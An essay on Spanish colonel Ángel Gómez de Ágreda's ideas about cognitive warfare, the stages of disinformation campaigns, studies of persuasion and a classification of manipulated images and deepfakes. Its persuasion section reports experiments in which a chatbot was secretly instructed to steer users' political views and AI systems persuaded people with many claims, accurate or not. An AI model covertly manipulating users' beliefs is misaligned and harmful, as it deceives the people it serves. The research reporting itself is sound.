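# Ángel Gómez de Ágreda on cognitive warfare, disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion

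## Who Gómez de Ágreda is and what he means by the cognitive domain

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda is a colonel in the Spanish Air and Space Force, now in the reserve, who writes about the manipulation of perceptions in war and politics. His main subject is what Spanish officers call the *ámbito cognitivo*, or cognitive domain, the part of a conflict that takes place in people's perceptions, beliefs, emotions and decisions. Armed forces classify their operations by whether they take place on land, at sea, in the air, in outer space or in computer networks. For about a decade, Western militaries have argued over whether the human mind belongs on that list, and Gómez de Ágreda led the team that worked on a Spanish definition of the cognitive domain.

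### Career and books

He came to the subject through flying and then cyber defence. According to the publisher Ariel's biography for his latest book, *Un mundo falaz* (2026), he is a military transport pilot and parachutist who ran cooperation at Spain's Joint Cyber Defence Command, worked as chief geopolitical analyst at the Ministry of Defence and served as defence attaché in South Korea and Japan. He has a doctorate in organisational engineering from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and has continued to write with people from that university, including the emeritus professor Gonzalo León. He wrote *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial en la guerra* (2025) with León and David Ramírez, an analyst at the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos (the Defence Ministry's strategic studies institute). The paper lists him as director of the firm Europavia Middle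 East.

Ariel published Gómez de Ágreda's *Mundo Orwell* on 5 March 2019 and a new edition on 29 October 2025, 75 years after George Orwell's death. The book covers privacy, the future of work and the manipulation of information. He stated its argument about manipulation most plainly in a February 2020 interview with Fundación Pablo VI. People, he said, are the victims, the weapon and the battlefield of an invisible war, because it is fought in their feelings and their understanding of the world. In his account, users see reality through digital platforms, which filter the mass of available information. He also holds users partly responsible, because they pass on false stories and value comfort above security or freedom.

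*Un mundo falaz* ("A deceitful world"), dated 25 February 2026, applies the same concern to geopolitics. Ariel presents it as a study of how technology, disinformation and rivalry between powers shape people's view of reality without their noticing, as Asia rises and the older democracies decline. On this view, the contest is over who defines the truth as well as who holds power.

### The Spanish definition

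His fullest statement of the concept is in *Una nueva taxonomía del uso de la imagen en la conformación interesada* (Gómez-de-Ágreda, Feijóo and Salazar-García, 2021), an academic journal article that classifies manipulated images and explains the military thinking behind the classification. According to a note in the article, Gómez de Ágreda led more than thirty experts from several academic disciplines in defining the cognitive domain for the Spanish armed forces. The concept was then complete but still lacked official approval.

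The passage that defines the cognitive domain cites *Implicaciones del ámbito cognitivo en las operaciones militares*, a working paper that the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos published in 2020. The reference list of Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues credits it to six people: José Luis Calvo Albero, David Fernando Andrés Menárguez, Marta Peirano, Vicente Moret Millás, Miguel Peco Yeste and Daniel Donoso Rodríguez. Gómez de Ágreda led the team and brought its concept to academic readers, but he is not listed as an author of the working paper, and the definition is the group's collective work.

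The cognitive domain is defined as a non-physical space of operations within the wider information environment. It covers the actions, processes and effects that bear on human perception, whether of individuals, organised groups or whole societies. The domain is linked to people's capacity to judge and decide, and to their sense of belonging to a group. For defence purposes it also includes beliefs, emotions and motivation, and the aim is to change the outward behaviour of people caught up in a conflict. A campaign that changed opinions but not behaviour would presumably have failed.

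No one can act on the cognitive domain directly, because a belief changes only through something its holder sees, hears or undergoes. Operations in the other five domains reach it indirectly. A missile strike or a malware attack has its own effects on the ground or in a network, and it also alters what an audience perceives and feels. Gómez de Ágreda and his co-authors take this point from Peco Yeste.

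In *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, and Peter Clarke, one of the main writers of the alliance's strategic communications doctrine, compare two attacks on the same bridge. One commander destroys it to cut a supply route, and the people living nearby conclude that their government cannot protect them. Another destroys it to make them reach that conclusion. Krewson and Clarke argue that only the second attack belongs to the cognitive fight, even though the explosion is identical.

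This indirectness makes "domain" an odd word. In *El dominio cognitivo en las operaciones multidominio*, García Servert and Calvo Albero (2022) give the usual test, which is that a domain has specialised forces that can manoeuvre and achieve strategic effects in it. A space that no force can enter meets that test only if it is read generously. The two officers, the second of whom is also the first-named author of the 2020 working paper, still accept the cognitive as a sixth domain, but they admit that it will be hard to settle how a "cognitive component command" would work and whom it would command.

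The definition also covers technical systems that can imitate human intellectual processes, even partly, or condition them. Where software helps to make a decision or makes it alone, an attacker can target the software's perception instead of the person's. The software may have absorbed human prejudices through its training or programming, and it also has weaknesses of its own. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues cite an object that any person recognises as a turtle but an image classifier labels a rifle, and road signs with alterations that people don't notice but that can mislead a self-driving car.

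NATO's thinking has moved in the same direction. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, counts both human and machine cognition as targets. The word "condition" is broad, though. The algorithm that ranks posts on a social network conditions human thinking every day, so the definition includes a good deal of civilian business in a space of military operations.

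### Will, deception and false news

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues base this definition on the claim that the combatant's will has always been the centre of gravity of military operations (the thing on which an opponent's strength depends). They cite Sun Tzu, the Chinese strategist of *The Art of War*, who held deception to be the supreme art. They also cite Kautilya, the Indian political adviser traditionally credited with the *Arthashastra*, who recommended spreading unease among a rival's population until its will weakened and it submitted. Both treated force as a last resort and advised rulers not to destroy an adversary if they could avoid it. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues conclude that action against an opponent's will is political before it is military, and that a state's highest authorities are responsible for it, whoever carries it out.

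The ancient texts show that the aim is old, but they offer less support for Gómez de Ágreda's further argument, in the Fundación Pablo VI interview, that because war is a confrontation of wills, whoever alters our will can be said to commit an act of war. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist from whom soldiers inherit the idea of imposing one's will, made force part of his definition. Without force, it is hard to say why an advertising campaign or a hard-fought election would not qualify. García Servert and Calvo Albero also place the centre of gravity elsewhere. They see the battle in the cognitive domain as one over credibility, which the defending side has to earn and cannot simply guard.

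Three terms recur in his work, and the differences between them matter for the argument over cognitive warfare. He and his co-authors follow the philosopher Don Fallis in defining disinformation as misleading information that has the function of deceiving, which excludes honest mistakes, however harmful. An influence operation is a planned effort to change what an audience perceives or does in the interest of whoever runs it, and disinformation is one tool for doing this. A hybrid strategy combines conventional weapons with political, cyber and influence action and with irregular methods such as terrorism or guerrilla fighting. Disinformation can be used within such a strategy without conventional forces or a declared state of hostilities.

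He also draws a distinction that is lost in English. Spanish speakers usually translate "fake news" as *noticias falsas*, news with false content. He prefers *falsas noticias*, things falsely presented as news, whether or not their content is true. His report with León and Ramírez describes Russian operators copying the websites of well-known media by buying similar addresses and imitating the design. An article on a counterfeit *Der Spiegel* page would be a *falsa noticia* even if every sentence in it were accurate.

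The distinction matters in practice because a fact-checker who tests sentences one by one would pass that article. Krewson and Clarke similarly hold that manipulators do best with true material, when they seize on a real grievance and inflame it. The 2021 article does not keep to the distinction strictly, and uses *noticias falsas* in the ordinary sense when it reports how much false news circulated on Twitter during the 2016 American election.

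### Whether "cognitive warfare" is new, and whether it is war

Cognitive warfare is hostile action meant to change how people perceive, judge and decide, and sceptics ask what that adds to propaganda and psychological operations. García Servert and Calvo Albero largely concede the point. They recall that Lenin and Mao made propaganda a major instrument of conflict but kept it outside the military sphere, under the name of political warfare. Twentieth-century armies limited themselves to psychological operations, which were meant only to make military operations easier. Then the internet and the smartphone made every citizen permanently connected. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the proposal for a new domain moved from the universities into military planning. In their account, the cognitive domain covers political warfare with far better tools, and the real novelty is that soldiers now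 plan for it.

León and colleagues unintentionally supply some evidence for the sceptics. They present a story from Korea in 1950 as one of the first modern demonstrations of cognitive war. In the story, which they take from the website of a group called Goberna, leaked messages and fake radio broadcasts convinced Chinese troops that their own leaders were betraying them, and some deserted. If the story is accurate, it describes a very traditional psychological operation.

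Defenders answer in two ways. Krewson grants that cognitive warfare is not new but argues that its speed, technology's reach into daily life and knowledge of behaviour and the brain have all increased. Gómez de Ágreda and his 2021 co-authors argue similarly that two changes amount to a difference in kind: the audience is now universal, and a manipulator can tailor messages using millions of pieces of data, mined from social networks, about the victim and the victim's surroundings. Krewson, writing with Clarke, goes further and calls the comparison with propaganda and psychological operations a category mistake. They describe propaganda as a way of delivering an idea and psychological operations as a capability for crafting and delivering messages, which makes both of them instruments of cognitive warfare, as a torpedo is an instrument of submarine warfare.

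That refutes the claim that cognitive warfare is only propaganda, since bombing a bridge to dishearten a town is not propaganda. It is less useful to a defender, because whether the strike counts depends on the attacker's main purpose, which the people under attack can seldom see. Air forces were also bombing cities to break morale long before anyone spoke of cognitive warfare.

The published criticism concerns the boundaries of the concept. In a 2024 article in *Frontiers in Big Data*, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design*, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg charged NATO's concept with "conceptual stretching", meaning that it overlaps with related concepts until the distinctions become unclear. NATO's own wording partly supports them. In July 2024 NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command that developed the concept, described the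 threat as a war fought "with lies and manipulation". The definition that León and colleagues quote from the same command refers to activities that affect attitudes and behaviour. The concept NATO approved in 2025 refers to "the fight for cognitive superiority", and its architect now insists that cognitive warfare is neither disinformation nor an activity that anyone carries out. The term's meaning has changed so much in about two years that it cannot be considered settled. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* also criticises analysts for describing a campaign, interpreting its meaning and suggesting a psychological pathway all at once, although these are separate tasks.

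Gómez de Ágreda's position has also shifted a little. In the 2025 report, he, León and Ramírez write that no formal definition exists, and that cognitive war is a specialised form of hybrid action centred on handling information for military ends. Krewson and Clarke would object that "hybrid" describes how an attacker combines instruments, while "cognitive" describes the attacker's target. His 2021 definition, in which physical operations also affect the mind, is closer to their view.

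Official doctrine lags behind all of this. NATO has approved a concept, which is a proposal for doctrine to adopt, but by September 2026 doctrine had adopted little of it. According to Krewson and Clarke, the alliance's doctrine for psychological operations is the first publication in the strategic communications family to cite the concept by name. They write of a cognitive "dimension" that crosses every domain, and in 2025 Krewson was still urging NATO to treat it as a contested domain in its own right. In June 2026, a conference of military education leaders from allied and partner countries framed the human mind as a battlespace, according to Aspenia Online's *The expansion of cognitive warfare, and how to cope with it*. The United States had no agreed definition at the start of that year. The Pentagon had until 31 March to produce one, and Small Wars Journal (2026) advised it to start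 from NATO's.

Spain's position is less clear. According to García Servert and Calvo Albero, the Spanish term *ámbito cognitivo* corresponds roughly to what NATO calls the information environment, so the Spanish and NATO terms do not match. The Defence Staff coordinates strategic communications, which Juan Luis Sánchez Sánchez describes as covering measures for the cognitive domain, including psychological and influence operations. In September 2025, León, Ramírez and Gómez de Ágreda were still using NATO's definition of cognitive war rather than a Spanish one.

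Even Krewson calls the word "warfare" somewhat misleading, because military strength alone cannot deal with a problem that lies mostly in civil society. García Servert and Calvo Albero give more specific reasons: most disinformation has no military origin or target, only a small part comes from abroad, and in a democracy an effective disinformation campaign can be entirely legal. Krewson and Clarke, who want NATO to take the offensive abroad, still leave the defence of the home population to civilian institutions.

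Gómez de Ágreda describes an invisible war so continuous that, by his own account, it becomes indistinguishable from peace. His 2025 report contains a good argument against talking about war this way. In it, León and colleagues describe a detection threshold, the intensity at which a government recognises hostile hybrid action. A government that sets the threshold too high misses attacks, while one that sets it too low treats every event as hybrid war and overwhelms the people who have to respond. A definition of war that includes every attempt to alter someone's will sets the threshold about as low as possible.

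## How to recognise a disinformation campaign and judge its effect

To set a sensible detection threshold, a government needs to know what a campaign looks like while it is still running. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues, relying mostly on work that Mahairas and Dvilyanski published in 2018, describe a campaign from the attacker's side as a sequence that falls into five stages. A defender has to work out how each stage looks from outside, and several look like ordinary politics.

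### The five stages

Disinformation campaigns usually widen an existing division in an opponent's public debate rather than create a new one. They can exploit a shortage of information just as effectively, because anxious people who have heard nothing official will accept a story that eases their uncertainty. The 2021 article gives the example of the Covid-19 lockdowns, when people saw little of the world except through a screen and rumours filled the gaps in scientists' knowledge.

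Nothing is visible at this stage, because the attacker has only noticed a weakness. A defender can still look first for the same weaknesses, in disputes that are already bitter and questions that officials have left unanswered. In *Un mundo falaz*, an article for the magazine *Telos* that shares its title with his 2026 book, Gómez de Ágreda argues that it is very hard to disinform a culture unlike one's own, because every people has its own tradition of storytelling and lying. If he is right, foreign operators need local material and local voices. Carme Colomina, writing in the 2026 yearbook of the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, reports that European researchers have found campaigns relying more on domestic resources. A defender who watches only foreign accounts would miss much of the activity.

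Next the operators obtain or make the content. A good lie contains something the audience can verify, and it is usually at least as coherent as reality. A story in which every detail supports the same conclusion therefore deserves some suspicion. The 2021 article also lists techniques from the Spanish journalist Álex Grijelmo that require no false statements, such as insinuation, missing context, and giving a trivial fact more prominence than an important one.

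Evidence from the pandemic fits this description. Scott Brennen and three co-authors examined 225 items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. According to the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 Opinion*, a summary of their work, 38% of the items were completely fabricated, while most twisted or reworked true information.

Several platforms then carry the story. Some lend it credibility, others make it go viral, and the combination hides where it began. Operators sometimes steal the credibility. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues cite a 2020 BBC report about foreign services that used Western media to publish slanted material against NATO. This stage leaves the most evidence. Colomina's list of tools includes automated fake accounts, freelancers who sell amplification, exchanges of "likes" and browser extensions that act without the user's permission.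 An investigator would look for identical wording on supposedly unrelated accounts, or for a story whose first publisher nobody can find.

In the fourth stage, real people take over, often out of indignation. The 2021 article notes that they may be indignant for or against the message. People who share a story to denounce it also help to spread it. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, analysed 126,301 rumour cascades on Twitter (a cascade is the chain of retweets from one post). They found that emotional wording helps to explain why true and false rumours spread differently. This supports the article's emphasis on emotion, though the study does not single out indignation.

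Corrections are shared less than the stories they correct. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found an average of 27.3 shares per false story and 7.12 per debunking.

Finally, the story dominates public debate. Ministers answer questions about it, newspapers cover the row, and other subjects get little attention. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues consider the campaign successful at this point, whatever people end up believing.

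A genuine scandal goes through many of the same stages. It touches an old grievance, makes people angry and fills the news for a week. A disinformation campaign differs in the second and third stages, where someone sets out to mislead and hides who is spreading the material. A government that treated public anger as evidence of a campaign would soon be treating its own critics as enemy agents.

### Why confusion may be enough

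According to the 2021 article, disinformation campaigns more often aim to create discord and confusion than to convince anybody. The article quotes Yuri Bezmenov, a KGB defector, from a 1984 video. He said Soviet disinformation was meant to change people's perception of reality until nobody, however much information they had, could reach sensible conclusions about defending themselves, their families or their country.

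Bezmenov, who had defected in 1970, was describing what the Soviet services hoped to do, and his testimony is not evidence that they succeeded. The idea is still plausible. A persuader has to bring people to one conclusion and keep them there, whereas someone who only wants them to stop trusting what they read can use two contradictory stories. The idea also explains why, as Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues point out, refuting lies one at a time achieves so little, since the distrust remains after each refutation.

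In the military definition, the aim is to change behaviour. Confusion can fit that definition if it leads people to stay at home on election day or a government to hesitate in a crisis. The article mentions effects on deterrence and even on decisions about nuclear war.

In the *Telos* article, Gómez de Ágreda compares disinformation to polystyrene packing, which fills the available space and leaves room only for what leads us to a conclusion someone else wants. He recommends asking at least once a day which data are missing. This is good advice, but steering readers to a chosen conclusion means persuading them rather than confusing them. Persuasion and confusion call for different defences, and he does not always keep them separate.

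### What digital technology changed

Gómez de Ágreda argues that digital campaigns differ in kind from older propaganda because of the universal audience and tailored messages already described, and because of the business model of social networks. These networks make money from feelings and depend on the attention economy, the business of capturing and selling people's attention, which favours whatever is surprising and new. News also goes stale quickly, so a fake can be fairly crude, because the audience has moved on by the time anyone has examined it. The most precise form of tailoring is spear phishing, where a fraudster uses personal data about one victim to write a convincing email.

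Gómez de Ágreda had already discussed data in his 2019 TEDx talk, *War Within the People*, which placed the battlefield in information and described a world of headlines where companies own people's data. The *Telos* article adds two points that he thinks studies of disinformation overlook because they concentrate on the technology. The first is that creating narratives, once a craft, is now an industrial and scientific process. Researchers trying to build machines that think have learned a great deal about how people think, and manipulators can use that knowledge. The second is that people try to live at the pace of their machines, so they focus on the decision and skip the reasoning that should come before it. They feel free because they have more data, though they neither gathered nor analysed it.

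He illustrates this social change with a photograph of croquettes. A friend waiting in a bar no longer writes to say so but sends a picture of the food, which conveys the place, the mood and the lack of hurry. People have gone from sharing opinions to sharing experiences, and they see the world through somebody else's eyes. This observation is good, but the claim that research on artificial intelligence has given propagandists a working science of persuasion is harder to accept without evidence.

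The individual elements have also turned out to be weaker than they sound. People fear tailoring most, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that existing research finds modest effects from political microtargeting, which means fitting a message to a narrow group. Most posts also reach hardly anyone, even though their potential audience is universal.

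### How fast false news spreads, and how much there is

In a 2021 article, Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues write that social networks distribute false news up to 70 times faster than verified news. They cite the 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, which doesn't contain that figure. *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later medical review, reports that the study found a falsehood was 70% more likely to be retweeted and the truth took six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Six is therefore the figure to use for comparing speeds, and the 2021 article seems to have mistaken 70% for 70 times.

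Another error in the article is the claim that the effect is especially strong for politics, terrorism, natural disasters, science, urban legends and financial information. Vosoughi and his co-authors found it stronger for politics than for the other subjects on that list. They also compared only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which leaves out most ordinary, uncontested news. The corrected finding still supports Gómez de Ágreda's argument, since false stories did spread farther and faster. According to the medical review, the top 1% of false cascades reached as many as 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

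The figures from Brennen and his co-authors need similar care. The 2021 article reports that 59% of false news stayed up on Twitter, 27% on YouTube and 24% on Facebook. These percentages come from a small sample of items that fact-checkers had already caught, so they don't measure how much false news each network carried. The article also cites a 900% rise in English-language fact-checks in early 2020, but this measures fact-checkers' activity and is a poor guide to how many falsehoods there were.

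The 2021 article cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the Western public would soon consume more false news than true. It relies on a secondary source, which dates the forecast to 2019 and says it would come true within two years. Gartner actually published it in October 2017, about people in "mature economies" and with 2022 as the date. Both deadlines have passed, and the available measurements of false news are far below a majority. The French election study found 4,888 shares of links to known false stories among 60 million political tweets, or about one in 12,000. Its list of false stories may have missed many, and most tweets are not news, so the share of false stories among news was certainly higher. But *Mis- and disinformation in social media*, a German review of health communication, also concludes that false information normally makes up only a small part of social media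 content.

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues, however, cite the Oxford researcher Philip Howard, who claims that Twitter users shared as much false news as true during the 2016 American campaign. Howard compared false news with true news, whereas the French researchers calculated a share of all political tweets, so both could be right. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter* still lists the prevalence of misinformation among the field's unsolved problems. Gartner's forecast remains unconfirmed and should not serve as a premise.

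### Platforms and cognitive sovereignty

His emphasis has moved from those who plant stories to the companies that distribute them. In El Plural's *Tres grandes tecnológicas tienen el control absoluto sobre la realidad* (2026), an interview about his book published on 13 September, he says three large technology companies have absolute control over reality and hold more power than states. The interview presents the book as an account of how algorithms take away our cognitive sovereignty, meaning a person's or society's control over how it forms judgements.

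His reasoning here builds on his older point that platforms filter what users see. In the *Telos* article he describes digital sensors as a new set of senses, which we trust as we trust our eyes. He argues that we have let algorithms interpret the world for us, out of laziness or to avoid blame for our mistakes. He writes that real freedom lies in having the option, not in the final action. Someone who only presses a button after software has done all the thinking is responsible for a choice they didn't make.

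That is a serious argument about dependence, but states have repeatedly shown that platforms do not have absolute control. *El asalto digital al poder* (García Martínez, 2024) cites the fine of 1.2 billion euros that Meta received in 2023. Meta can afford such a fine, which concerned transfers of personal data to the United States, not what users see. Brazil is a better test because it used a power over a platform that no platform has over a state. Its Supreme Court blocked the social network X nationwide in August 2024, and X returned in October only after it had suspended the accounts the court named, appointed a legal representative and paid its fines.

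These cases don't reduce platforms' power over attention. A court can order a company to remove an account, but the company still decides every day which posts hundreds of millions of people see first. If he means that no government has that kind of influence, he is probably right about democracies. Experiments are needed to test whether influence over what people notice becomes control over what they believe.

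### Whether such campaigns change opinions

The best evidence for alarm is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In the last experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

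The AI's advantage came from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. These findings support Gómez de Ágreda's picture of disinformation as saturation.

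Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They had also paid people to hold a political conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, which few would choose to do in everyday life.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens without that captive audience. Their experiment comes close to the scenario feared in the El Plural interview, in which a company quietly steers its users. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot plus one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

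Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation's effect equals about 21 percentage points and the covert effect about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never encountered it. Those who did were not much more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak argument. They also noticed it, and users in the covert group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

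Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that retrained its model to persuade might do better. A social network also chooses what to show its users, while the chatbot had to wait for them to bring up the economy. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a company can secretly rewrite its users' opinions through a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about a news feed.

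In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied a real foreign campaign. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during the 2016 election and linked the answers to what had appeared in each person's Twitter feed. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and the most exposed were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote Republican. Posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This was an observational study of one platform, so it cannot exclude small effects or effects elsewhere.

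All three studies measure persuasion, which Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues say is usually not the aim of a disinformation campaign. Only the Twitter study addresses discord, by measuring polarisation, and it found no polarisation that it could trace to the campaign. None of the studies tests whether a campaign leaves people unable to reach a conclusion. The only result on trust comes from Velez and colleagues, whose covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as everyone else did, but this does not measure trust in newspapers or elections.

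This leaves his central claim about confusion untested, and as it stands it would be hard to refute. If a campaign can succeed by confusing people without changing their opinions, researchers need to measure confusion to judge its effect. They could ask people before and after a campaign how sure they are of basic facts, which sources they would believe and whether they still intend to vote.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which fed years of doubt about whether the election was legitimate. The campaign did very well at the fifth stage, occupying the debate, and most of the people who kept it there were trying to expose it. Telling the public that three companies have absolute control over reality carries a similar risk.

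## How to classify a manipulated image or recording

Disinformation campaigns produce more pictures and recordings than anyone can examine. In their 2021 article, Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues propose a classification to help defenders decide which cases to handle first and how to respond to each. It sorts images by how heavily they have been manipulated and for what purpose.

### Two axes and four quadrants

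Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, sorted images into three groups: images taken out of context, memes and manipulated images. Gómez de Ágreda and his co-authors wanted a finer scale because they think the subtlest manipulations cause the most trouble. They also wanted it to cover the people behind an image and their intentions.

Their first axis has six degrees of manipulation:

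- **Out of context:** a genuine image from another time or place, such as photographs of riots in Chile that circulated as scenes from Catalonia.
- **Partial:** a genuine image that hides part of the scene. Cropped one way, an Associated Press photograph shows a soldier apparently about to shoot another. Cropped the other way, it shows a soldier giving a drink from his canteen.
- **Retouched:** an image or video with limited changes, including changes of playback speed.
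- **Digitally altered:** software has changed what the picture contains, as when someone added a German military vehicle to a photograph of a vandalised Jewish cemetery.
- **Deepfake:** machine learning has altered or imitated a face, body or voice so that it looks or sounds real.
- **Generated from nothing:** for example, a portrait of a person who doesn't exist, for use on a fake profile.

The distinction between retouching and altering is hard to apply consistently. The article itself calls a photograph "retouched" although someone had added a swastika tattoo to a policeman's arm, which changes the content of the picture.

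The second axis covers four aims: satire, advertising or propaganda, disinformation, and the construction of a narrative (the story through which an audience makes sense of events). Some researchers would leave satire out, because satirists don't mean to deceive. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues include it because people mistake it for fact.

Together the axes give four quadrants, each with the actor they expect to find there.

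| | Satire, advertising or propaganda | Disinformation or construction of a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| **Deepfakes and images generated from nothing** | Large companies and political parties | States running influence operations |
| **Images out of context, partial or retouched** | Ordinary users seeking attention | Interest groups trying to create conflict |

Digitally altered images presumably belong in the lower row, since they need only common software. The authors say that any actor with the resources can use any technique, and that the grid shows only which tools are easier for which actors to obtain. A face swap can be a harmless joke, an advertisement, disinformation or, in a pornographic video, a crime. The authors worry most about the right-hand column, because public pressure may force a government to act before anyone can prove that an image is fake or find out who made it.

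### The slowed video of Nancy Pelosi

In May 2019 a video spread in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. Someone had slowed genuine footage to about three-quarters of its speed and adjusted the pitch of her voice to keep it sounding natural. The article describes this case accurately. On the first axis the video counts as retouched, because the content of each frame stayed the same.

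The clip's aim is harder to determine. A user who posts it as a joke is making satire and belongs with the attention seekers, but one who presents it as evidence that the Speaker drinks is spreading disinformation and belongs with the interest groups. Because the footage is the same in both cases, a defender has to guess the user's motive before using the grid to classify it.

Suppose someone produced the same slurred speech with generative AI. Viewers would see much the same thing and the aim could be identical, but the video would move up to "deepfake" and into the quadrant where the authors expect a state to be responsible. It would also be harder to expose. Anyone can play the slowed clip next to the original recording and hear that it was slowed. If Pelosi never gave the speech, there is no original to compare, so an investigator has to look for traces of fabrication in the file or establish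 where she was that day.

A crude change can do as much harm as a sophisticated one. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues cite the trial of the policemen who beat Rodney King in Los Angeles. The court watched the video in slow motion, which could make King's reactions to the blows look like attempts to get up and resist, and the jury acquitted the officers.

### Qatar, Gabon and a cloned voice

The article says that a video of the Emir of Qatar criticising his Gulf partners led several of them to break off relations, but the false statements were written. Just after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency quoted a speech that the emir had supposedly given at a military ceremony. According to Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'*, witnesses confirmed that he attended but gave no speech. Hackers had broken into the website, and *Qatar begins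 probe after state news agency hacked* (Harding, 2017) reported that they had also broken into the agency's Twitter account. The case therefore does not belong on a scale of manipulated images. It is closer to what Gómez de Ágreda calls a *falsa noticia*, something falsely presented as news.

It also doesn't show what happens when the truth comes out too late. In *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), Qatar's Government Communications Office says that Qatar announced the hack immediately. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties twelve days later. Saudi and Emirati media had kept insisting that the report was true, and Al-Bab describes it as a pretext. A faster fact-check would not have helped, because these governments didn't want to believe it.

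Finding the culprit took time, which is consistent with the paper's argument. American investigators first suspected Russian hackers, according to a CNN report that Snopes (2017) quoted. In July 2017 unnamed US intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that the UAE had orchestrated the operation, which the UAE denies.

The video of Gabonese President Ali Bongo's New Year address was real. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo, called it a deepfake. Bongo had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people thought he was dead. The government announced that he had had a stroke and then released the address, in which he looked stiff and seldom blinked. A week later, soldiers cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president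 and attempted a coup.

The 2021 article mentions the coup but not that it failed. It also says that Bongo's opponents went from distrusting the video to being certain that the opposite of what it showed was true. But one of them, the activist Marc Ona Essangui, accepted that the man on screen was Bongo, changed by a stroke, and still believed the government was hiding how ill he was.

At the time, Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told Mother Jones that something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs doubted that the recording was a deepfake. Neither would give a definite verdict. Later forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

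Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues use both cases to illustrate the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. The emir is a poor example because his denial was true. His case shows the opposite difficulty, that an honest denial sounds the same as a dishonest one. Gabon fits better, since people did dismiss genuine footage, but the benefit went to the president's opponents, some of whom may have sincerely believed the footage was fake.

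EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes a similar case from September 2025. Users who were already speculating about Donald Trump's health noticed glitches in one of his videos and suspected a deepfake. Farid attributed the glitches to an editing technique that smooths the join between two clips.

The article's third case is a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned a voice to trick the head of a British energy company into paying 240,000 dollars to a contractor. This matches the original *Wall Street Journal* report. The voice imitated the chief executive of the German parent company, and the money, 220,000 euros, went to a supposed Hungarian supplier. The company's insurer made the claim that software produced the voice. The case fits the grid badly because the grid doesn't include theft among its four aims or criminal gangs among its four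 expected actors.

### How common deepfakes are

According to the 2021 article, manipulators usually choose the simplest method that will achieve their purpose. Deepfakes were still marginal at the time, or at least nobody had detected many.

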